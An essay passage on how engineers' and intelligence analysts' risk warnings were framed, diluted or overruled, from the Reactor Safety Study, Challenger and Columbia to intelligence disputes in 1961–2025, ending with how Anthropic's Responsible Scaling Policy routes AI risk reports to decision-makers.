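Unlike the intelligence analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons programmes, engineers who estimate the risk from a reactor or a rocket can run experiments. They can test parts, count failures and state the result as a number. Inquiries into American nuclear and space projects still found that the engineers' doubts did not always reach decision-makers.

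### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the danger to the public from accidents at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new agency that had taken over the work, published the team's report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the team had to estimate the probability of one from the probabilities of smaller failures.

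An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and, based on the records of pumps and valves, emergency cooling is estimated to fail once in 100 attempts. That path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up all the paths it had found and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It then worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population to estimate the harm.

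Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the failures are independent. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fire disables all three systems, the accident becomes about 100 times more likely. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several supposedly independent systems in March 1975, seven months before the study appeared.

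The study's executive summary put the chance of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people in a given year at one in a million, about the same as for a meteor. According to notes under the charts, the nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way, so the chance could have been anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5 million. The text gave no range for this figure or for the 1 in 20,000.

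The comparison also counted only deaths soon after an accident. According to a table later in the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, and the total could reach several thousand. The summary compared these with the 17,000 cancers a year that the exposed population would have anyway, and said the increase would be hard to detect. The increase can accurately be described as 1 percent or as thousands of cancers, but the percentage alarms people much less.

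Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its summary. The regulator responded in 1977 by appointing a review group that included earlier critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the study had "greatly understated" the margins of error. It had too little data on many components and did not deal properly with common causes of failure such as fire. It may also have overstated the risk by giving little credit to operators who improvise in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. The experts who estimated the effects of radiation represented too narrow a range of scientific opinion, which made their stated uncertainty too small.

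This criticism was of the study's analytic confidence, not its likelihoods, a distinction that people arguing for or against nuclear power could easily miss. Harold Lewis, the physicist who led the review, explained it on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a rebuttal by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13.

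Lewis and colleagues called the executive summary a poor description of the report, written for the public in a "soothing tone". Policy makers read it far more than any other part. The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even specialists had trouble following a calculation from start to finish. This made the summary hard to check and uncertainty absorption hard to reverse, even though the evidence was public.

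The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the findings that January. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and stated that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975, its press release had called the study "realistic" and its chairman had called it "objective and meaningful". The commission continued to support the method, especially for comparing one design or type of accident with another, but ordered its staff to send out the study only with the review and the new statement attached.

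Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years would have been 2 percent. One accident is not enough to establish the true figure, but it is evidence against the estimate. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. Public debate focused on the estimate of total risk, the least reliable part of the study, and its more useful findings received too little attention.

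### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued that the weather was too cold to launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the argument over whether to launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers presented about 14 charts, some of them handwritten, in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the seals, explained that cold rubber is stiffer and slower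 to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. More soot had passed the first O-ring on the 53-degree flight than on any other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

Someone then pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also let soot past a ring. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not, though he knew colder was "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

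Their objection had some merit because the engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and among those flights alone the link with temperature looked weak. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four launches below 65 degrees had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that showing all the data would probably have changed the decision, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Boisjoly and others replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures.

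Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. When the call resumed, the company said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

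To explain his change of mind, Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he could not. This shift in the burden of proof can change the decision even if nobody changes their estimate of the risk. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley calculated from the earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees was at least 13 percent. Their figure is only a rough guide, because they were extrapolating well below 53 degrees and knew which part had failed. Still, a 13 percent chance of losing the crew is an overwhelming reason not to launch, even though it is far from proof that the launch will fail.

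The table shows how the warning changed as it moved up through NASA.

| Who received it | What they heard |
|---|---|
| NASA's booster managers, 27 January, evening | Do not launch below 53 degrees |
| The same managers, about 11 p.m. | Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive; launch |
| William Lucas, director of the Marshall center, about 5 a.m. | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, but everyone now agreed |
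| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme | Nothing about the O-rings |

Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. A written launch rule covered the weather in the recovery area, but no rule covered the temperature of the joints. Mulloy thought the O-rings were an issue for his own level of management, and that he had already resolved it. Lucas learned that some people had first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees, but he also saw a signed document from Thiokol recommending launch.

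Another contractor's warning failed that morning because of its wording. Ice covered the launch tower, and a senior manager at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that it was not safe to launch. His representative told the 9 a.m. meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small additional risk that Rockwell could not quantify. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof that launching was unsafe.

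### Whether anyone hid the risk

The simplest account of Challenger is that engineers knew the danger and managers silenced them to keep to a schedule. The commission gave this some support when it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected it as the main explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had together redefined the damage as acceptable, one flight at a time, while following the rules, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

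Testimony to the commission supports much of her account. One of the charts Boisjoly used that night, taken from an earlier briefing, gave the reasons for continuing to fly with damaged seals. The booster project did not classify ring erosion as an anomaly, so NASA's anomaly-reporting system did not pick it up. Thiokol's managers were reassured by a test in which a ring still sealed after losing three times as much rubber as any ring had lost in flight.

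Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, attacked this "safety factor" of three in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers did not intend it to crack at all and do not know how far the next crack will go.

Vaughan's account explains less well what superiors were told. In July 1985 NASA made the seal problem a formal constraint on launching, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. He may have thought the risk acceptable, but the people above him had no chance to disagree. Protecting whistleblowers might have solved the problem if it was only concealment, but if Vaughan is right, an organisation also needs someone to re-examine risks that everybody has openly accepted.

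### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The record of earlier rockets did not support management's figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that on crewed flights the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

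Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over the risk of the shuttle's main engines failing. Management again put it at 1 in 100,000 and Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA's management than to Marshall's engineers, so being an engineer did not guarantee a realistic estimate. Feynman could not tell whether managers exaggerated to protect their funding or believed what they said.

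The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in its loss. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

### The Columbia slide

Columbia, the second shuttle lost, broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During its launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage during the flight and presented slides to mission staff on 24 January.

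One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that a computer model had predicted more damage to the heat-resistant tiles than tests had produced, but a hurried manager could easily take the title to mean that the shuttle was safe. Further down, among several levels of indented bullets, the slide stated that the flight was well outside the test data. The last line gave the volume of the foam that hit the wing as about 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3. The comparison in the title was almost worthless because the foam was about 640 times the size of anything tested.

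Tufte published a critique of the slide, arguing that PowerPoint encourages writers to chop up an argument and bury its most important part. He noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that could destroy the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on his analysis in its 2003 report. The board said it was easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake, and it criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers.

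Others see the slide as a symptom, and much of the board's report supports them. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Before the analysis was finished, they had already failed to act on engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. The engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and they had little chance of doing so without the pictures. The mission managers heard only a spoken summary of the analysis, so a better slide might never have reached them. And the slide dealt with tiles, while the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's front edge.

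A title such as "Foam 640 times larger than anything tested" would still have helped whoever gave the spoken summary. It would have been easy to write, but it probably would not have changed the minds of managers who had already decided that foam was harmless.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Investigators studied Challenger and Columbia because both flights ended in disaster. Inquiries into failures cannot show how often managers rightly overrule warnings as strong as the ones that preceded these accidents. Suppose engineers object to 20 of 100 launches, managers overrule them every time, and one of the 20 flights crashes. An inquiry will study the objection to that flight and find that it was right, but no commission will take testimony about the other 19 objections, which may have been just as well argued. The commission found that ice did not cause the Challenger accident, so Rockwell's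 warning about the ice would probably be forgotten if the O-rings had held.

That does not excuse the managers. In this example, only 5 percent of objections are followed by a crash, but a 5 percent chance of killing the crew is far too high a risk to take to avoid a day's delay. The inquiries can show that the reasoning was bad, as when people demanded proof of failure, but they are much weaker evidence that the outcome was easy to foresee.

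Hindsight makes this worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more predictable than people who do not know it do. Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known what the hearings later revealed. They were probably sincere, but they testified after seven people had died. The review of the Reactor Safety Study is stronger evidence in this respect, because Lewis and colleagues criticised the study's error margins before Three Mile Island.

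Studying near misses would provide more cases, but Lewis and colleagues warned that people can easily misjudge how near they were. An appendix to the Reactor Safety Study had calculated a 63 percent chance that four valves at Browns Ferry would fail sooner than they did. The calculation assumed random failures, but the valves failed because they ran out of compressed air. The same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. A space agency, or an AI developer deciding whether to launch a model, would learn more by recording every serious objection when someone raises it, along with a probability, and later checking how the overruled ones turned out.

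## Case histories: leaders committed to a policy and the analysis they received

The managers who overruled Thiokol's engineers had a launch schedule to keep. A president may have committed to a policy, with a war or an election depending on it, before the analysis of it arrives. The political scientists Robert Jervis and Joshua Rovner have tried to explain how leaders in that position treat their analysts. Their accounts overlap but differ on when a leader will try to change the analysis.

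### Two explanations

Jervis (2006) argued in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* that leaders claim to want the best intelligence but don't, because good intelligence tends to cast doubt on what they are doing. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises a later article in which he gives his reasons. Presidents need the agencies' backing to win public support for a policy. They also need to sleep at night, which is easier if they believe their policy is better than every alternative in every respect. Finally, a president's doubts can spread to the people carrying out the policy and ruin it before it starts.

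Analysts are a poor source of confidence for policymakers. Steinberg, writing about the policymaker's side of the relationship, says that officials tend to see analysts as naysayers and are just as annoyed when an analyst sounds sure and turns out to be wrong.

In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) starts by asking why any president would risk a scandal by pressing analysts to change an estimate. Leaders do not have to read estimates or follow them, and a president who dislikes one can ignore it and ask a friend instead. Such politicisation can be direct, with rewards and threats tied to particular conclusions, or indirect, as some critics believed it was before the Iraq war.

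He argues that ignoring the analysts becomes too dangerous when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and at least one "critical constituency" opposes it. A critical constituency is a group able to wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a determined lobby. These critics could use a dissenting estimate effectively because the public assumes that intelligence agencies know secrets and have no political agenda. The same assumption makes the agencies' support very valuable to the leader. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, the Director of Central Intelligence sat directly behind him.

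If Jervis is right, almost any leader who has a policy, even a secret policy, will find doubt unwelcome. Rovner predicts that leaders will pressure analysts only when those leaders have committed to a policy publicly and face strong critics.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

President John F. Kennedy inherited his predecessor's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. He had made no public promise to carry it out, and he told the CIA official in charge that he could cancel it up to the end. But canceling it would have caused problems. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that the Guatemalan president wanted the exiles out of his country by the end of April, and that the CIA expected Cuba to receive Soviet jets soon. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, warned of a "disposal problem" because the men would have to go to the United States, where they would talk about the plan.

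The Joint Chiefs of Staff had by then said the plan had a "fair chance" of success. Their report included neither of the percentages later attached to that phrase. The 30 percent figure comes from an interview that the report's author, David Gray, gave about fifteen years later. The 25 percent figure in *Vague verbiage in forecasting* comes from the book *Superforecasting*.

*War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) shows that readers of the Chiefs' assessment interpreted it very differently. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked, so the Chiefs' private agreement on 30 percent may have been less solid than Gray remembered. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said just after the failure that he had known the Chiefs thought success unlikely, but had believed the United States would get no better opportunity to overthrow Fidel Castro. He understood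 the phrase correctly and still favoured the landing, so a plain "30 percent" would not necessarily have stopped it.

The famous phrase also came last in a list of 17 conclusions, most of them about practical difficulties. In the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs expected the landing itself to go well if it met little resistance, but they called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They thought the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or substantial reinforcement. Their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports, and they asked to send officers to check.

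The success of the Bay of Pigs invasion depended on an uprising, and the CIA was divided on whether one would happen. Its analysts had said repeatedly that Castro had massive popular support, but its planners assured Kennedy that a quarter of the population would actively help the invaders.

Three officers went to Guatemala. They put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. Together, these judgements meant that the chance of success was at most about 15 percent, half of Gray's 30 percent. The Chiefs then told Kennedy that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

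In February, moreover, the Chiefs had evaluated a landing at a different site, near the city of Trinidad. Kennedy took comfort from that plan's fall-back option. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, if the invaders failed at first, they could slip into the Escambray mountains and join the guerrillas there. In March he rejected Trinidad as too conspicuous and had the CIA find a quieter site. The new site, the Bay of Pigs, lay among swamps 80 miles from the mountains, and nobody pointed this out to him. The Chiefs still preferred Trinidad and said so in their report, but the senior civilians seem to have missed it.

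Nobody forced an analyst to change a conclusion. Rovner would expect this of a secret plan that faced no organised public opposition, but the case is weak support for his theory because many others would predict the same. Jervis's account fits less well than it first appears to. Kennedy kept asking sceptical questions, but the people with the strongest doubts softened them or kept quiet. The Chiefs regarded the plan as the CIA's business and thought it improper to volunteer opinions. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, sent Kennedy one memo against it and then stopped, fearing he would get a "name as a nuisance". The case shows how a warning can fail to reach a leader, but not how Kennedy would have treated a clear one.

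### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

By contrast, the commitment in Vietnam was very public. The American command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, had been announcing heavy enemy losses for years, and in mid-1967 it predicted that the enemy would soon be losing men faster than it could replace them.

In May the command counted 292,000 enemy personnel in South Vietnam. The CIA's analysts thought the total was probably around 500,000. Most of the gap came from irregulars, the part-time guerrillas and village militia. The command put these at about 113,000 and had not changed the figure for over a year and a half. Harold Ford, a former estimator, quotes an August 1967 cable from Westmoreland's deputy in his CIA history of the dispute. The deputy warned that including the militia would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000, when the press had heard 299,000. He expected reporters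 to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion", so he wanted the militia left out of the coming estimate.

In September the CIA's George Carver took a team to Saigon to settle the matter. He cabled home that the command was evidently under orders to keep the total below 300,000. Carver's colleague George Allen remembered Robert Komer, Westmoreland's civilian deputy, telling Carver over dinner that the true figure did not matter, because somebody would leak a larger one and cause a public disaster.

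Carver conceded a few days later. The two sides agreed to list 249,000 troops, to count 85,000 political workers separately, and to give no figure for the irregulars. Added together, the two numbers would have exceeded the ceiling. Participants disagree about whether Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered Carver to concede. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember doing so, and that the particular figures had not mattered to him as long as everyone agreed on them.

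The finished estimate came out on 13 November. Its conclusions listed 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or 208,000 at most. The previous year's estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000, so readers comparing the two would see a fall of at least 77,000. The text explained that the categories had changed, and its later discussion admitted that the enemy's full strength was "considerably greater". Ford thinks readers were bound to give these caveats less weight than the table of firm-looking numbers at the front.

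In late January 1968 the enemy attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Ford argues that the deliberate understatement of enemy strength had left American leaders vulnerable to the shock. He worked for the CIA and was writing for it, but some of his colleagues disagreed. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the lower figures had been about right, and the head of the agency's analysis called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". In a 1975 *Harper's* article, Sam Adams, the analyst who had pushed hardest for a large total, accused military intelligence of deliberately understating the enemy's numbers, as Moïse notes in a bibliography of the dispute.

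Some of the officers defending the 300,000 figure did not believe it. The chief of Westmoreland's order-of-battle section told Allen in July 1967 that he personally agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000, but that his hands were tied. Colonel Daniel Graham, who led the command's side of the argument, later told Allen that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure either. This helps to separate the two explanations. A man who needs reassurance persuades himself that the low number is true, but these officers believed it was false, and the cables from Saigon are about what the press would write. That matches Rovner's mechanism almost exactly, although in Ford's account most of the pressure came from the generals and diplomats in Saigon and not from President Lyndon Johnson in person.

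McNamara's case is hard to reconcile with either account. He was as committed to the war as anyone, yet he sought out analysis that might cast doubt on it. In 1966 he asked the CIA for a private study of whether North Vietnam would give up, and its analysts concluded that the measures the United States was planning probably would not make it do so. General Bruce Palmer, a historian of the war, believed that the study did much to change McNamara's mind. In April 1967 McNamara asked the agency for its own regular count of enemy forces, an extraordinary request to make of a civilian body. His public commitment did not stop him from reconsidering the war, though he may have kept his doubts private because of it.

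### Iran, 2007

In October 2007 President George W. Bush said publicly that anyone who wanted to avoid a third world war should want to keep Iran from learning how to make a nuclear weapon. He was pressing other governments for sanctions and had not ruled out force. Seven weeks later his administration published the key judgements of a new National Intelligence Estimate. In the opening sentence the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

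The agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme was still stopped in mid-2007, and thought Iran was at least keeping the option open. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants, which were still running and could in time supply the material for a bomb. The estimate's first line was therefore accurate under that definition but easy to misread as "Iran is no longer a nuclear danger". Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in February 2008 that he would have liked to present it differently, because the halted work was arguably the least important part of the programme.

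Bush disliked the finding. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he wrote that it "tied my hands on the military side", since he could hardly explain bombing a country whose weapons programme his intelligence agencies thought had stopped. He also wondered whether the analysts were overcorrecting for their mistake on Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency's later findings broadly support the analysts' judgement. The agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a bomb before the end of 2003, and that only scattered work had continued afterwards.

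Both of Rovner's conditions were present, since Bush had committed himself in public and faced a hostile Congress. Yet he published the judgement instead of having it rewritten. He expected it to leak anyway, and after the inquiries into Iraq any sign of pressure on the analysts would have been ruinous. Rovner claims only that his conditions make politicisation more likely, so one exception doesn't refute him, but it suggests that leaders weigh the consequences of getting caught. The estimate constrained Bush because the public believes the intelligence agencies, which is also why Rovner says leaders find them worth pressing.

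The opening "high confidence" probably helped as well, even though such labels are not reliable. In 2005 the agencies had also expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

### Two assessments and three dismissals, 2025

In March 2025, President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows the deportation of citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. He proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. On that basis, the administration flew more than 100 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, and opponents challenged the administration in court.

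The National Intelligence Council reached a different view in a memo of 7 April. It judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Analysts at the Federal Bureau of Investigation partly dissented because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate. According to emails that the *New York Times* reported in May, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for the draft to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Trump or Gabbard.

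The memo, with its main judgement intact, became public in early May through a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said that she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies, which implied that the analysts were at fault. Her critics saw the dismissals themselves as politicization.

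The second case began in June, when American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and Trump announced that the sites were "completely and totally obliterated". Within days the press obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its analysts thought the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months, and marked the judgement "low confidence".

The White House called the assessment flatly wrong. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that it was preliminary and that the analysts themselves had little confidence in it. Both points were true, and an estimate made so soon after a raid deserves caution. But the thin evidence supported "obliterated" no better than it supported "a few months". The administration needed other evidence for its claim, and John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, soon cited some when he said that Iran would need years to rebuild several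 key facilities.

In August Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him and did not elaborate. Many people linked the dismissal to the June assessment, which is plausible. But Hegseth removed the heads of the Navy Reserve and the Navy's special forces at the same time, and neither was involved in estimating damage in Iran.

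These cases fit Rovner's account well, because Trump had made both claims in public and had critics ready to exploit any contradiction. They also fit Jervis's account. They show that direct pressure can fail to change an assessment and still influence analysts later. The council did not give Kent the conclusion he would have preferred, but every analyst who stayed knows what happened to its leaders. Rovner would call that a tacit signal, and it works whether or not Gabbard intended it.

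### How leaders respond

Leaders in these cases responded to unwelcome analysis in six ways, some much more visible to outsiders than others.

| Response | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | McNamara, reading the CIA's study of 1966 | Little, until memoirs and archives appear |
| Ignore it | Johnson's administration, early in the Vietnam War | Little, since nothing happens |
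| Discount the source | Officials pointing to "low confidence" in 2025 | Public statements |
| Ask for a rewrite | The command in Saigon in 1967; Kent in 2025 | Cables or emails, if somebody releases them |
| Use it selectively | Supporters of the Cuban landing, who kept citing the "fair chance" | The quotation at once, the full text often decades later |
| Replace the analyst | Gabbard's dismissal of Collins and Langan-Riekhof | The dismissal, but seldom the real reason |

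One leader can combine several of these responses. Bush accepted the Iran estimate enough to publish it and feel bound by it, but he also suspected that the analysts who wrote it had overcorrected.

Some of the ways leaders respond to analysis are often legitimate. According to the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, officials' complaints usually mix hardball politics with real criticism of analysts' work. Jervis thinks people allege politicisation too easily. A minister who sends a paper back may be checking it properly or demanding a different answer, and Jervis suspects that observers judge which by whether they support the policy.

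That warning is sound for ambiguous cases, such as the persistent questioning before the Iraq war, but weaker when the people asking for changes put their reasons in writing. Westmoreland's deputy and Kent both objected to how others would use a document. An official checking the work instead asks about sources and reasoning, and will accept a more awkward conclusion if the evidence supports it.

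### Whether stronger analysis persuades or provokes

The firmness of a judgement does not explain how committed leaders responded in these cases. The cases from 1967 and 2025 might suggest that a firm, well-supported judgement only makes such a leader fight harder, and in the experiments with Danish councillors, extra figures did not sway those who disliked the answer. But the firm judgement on Iran in 2007 held a president back, the CIA's 1966 study apparently changed McNamara's mind, and the assessment that drew the angriest reply in 2025 was one of "low confidence". Publicity explains the responses somewhat better, because the sharpest quarrels were over documents that had reached the press or that officials expected to reach it.

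That pattern may arise because quarrels become public more often than quiet changes of mind. Suppose strong analysis persuades 80 leaders in 100 and provokes the other 20. If the public eventually hears of 18 of the quarrels but only 5 of the changes of mind, quarrels will make up 78 percent of the known cases. A historian relying on those cases would wrongly conclude that strong analysis usually provokes leaders.

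There are also too few cases for the number of possible causes. Leaders differ in whether they have made a public commitment and whether they face strong critics, and the analysis may be firm or tentative, secret or public. Those four differences allow 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The possible causes also tend to occur together. Rovner notes that leaders usually commit themselves on the issues where friction with intelligence agencies is likely, so the commitment may not cause the friction. Barack Obama wanted to hear his advisers' doubts about the compound in Abbottabad, but he had made no public commitment about it, so nobody can say whether his openness came from his temperament or from that lack of commitment.

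Rovner tries to reduce the problem by comparing cases in pairs. The most useful pair compares two periods of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. The administration at first ignored unwelcome intelligence on the war, and later pressed the agencies to change it. Early on, the CIA told Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism even if South Vietnam did, which undercut his main argument for fighting. He did not welcome this assessment, but he could ignore it while the public paid little attention to the war. In early 1964 only 37 percent of Americans were paying more than passing attention to Vietnam, but by the end of 1965 nearly all had heard of the war.

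Johnson presumably needed to believe in his policy as much in 1964 as in 1967, so the change in how he treated intelligence favours Rovner's explanation over the psychological half of Jervis's. But other things had changed besides public attention. By 1967 hundreds of thousands of American troops were in Vietnam, and the dispute was about a total that any reporter could compare with the previous year's. Such a total is harder to ignore than an opinion about Vietnam's neighbours.

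## AI developers: who writes the risk evaluation and who decides on it

Analysts who assess the dangers of a new AI model usually work for the company that built it, and the executives who read their findings decide whether to release it. An intelligence analyst may want to please a minister, but these analysts report to executives who are selling the product being assessed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, have each published rules for making decisions based on such findings.

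Much of the analysts' work concerns capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. A finding that a model does not reach a threshold is called a rule-out, and is usually the most convenient result for the company.

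### Anthropic's risk reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, what the evidence shows about their abilities and behaviour, and which safeguards are in place. It must also assess the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The process from report to decision has four steps.

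1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The authors may revise the draft in response.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the internal comments and any outside ones. These two people decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.
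4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company who elect members of the board.

Internal criticism therefore accompanies the report, whereas the CIA's white paper on Iraq reduced the Energy Department's objections to "some believe". But the board and the Trust normally receive the report and the criticism after the decision.

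They must approve the report themselves if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the existing risk from other companies' models. Suppose rival models create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's next model would raise it to 2.1 percent. Anthropic could accurately write either that its model adds a tenth of a percentage point or that the industry's models together create a 2.1 percent risk. The policy limits this sort of framing by committing the company to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, however little it adds.

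Anthropic can start using a model internally between risk reports. If the next report covers that model, it must discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

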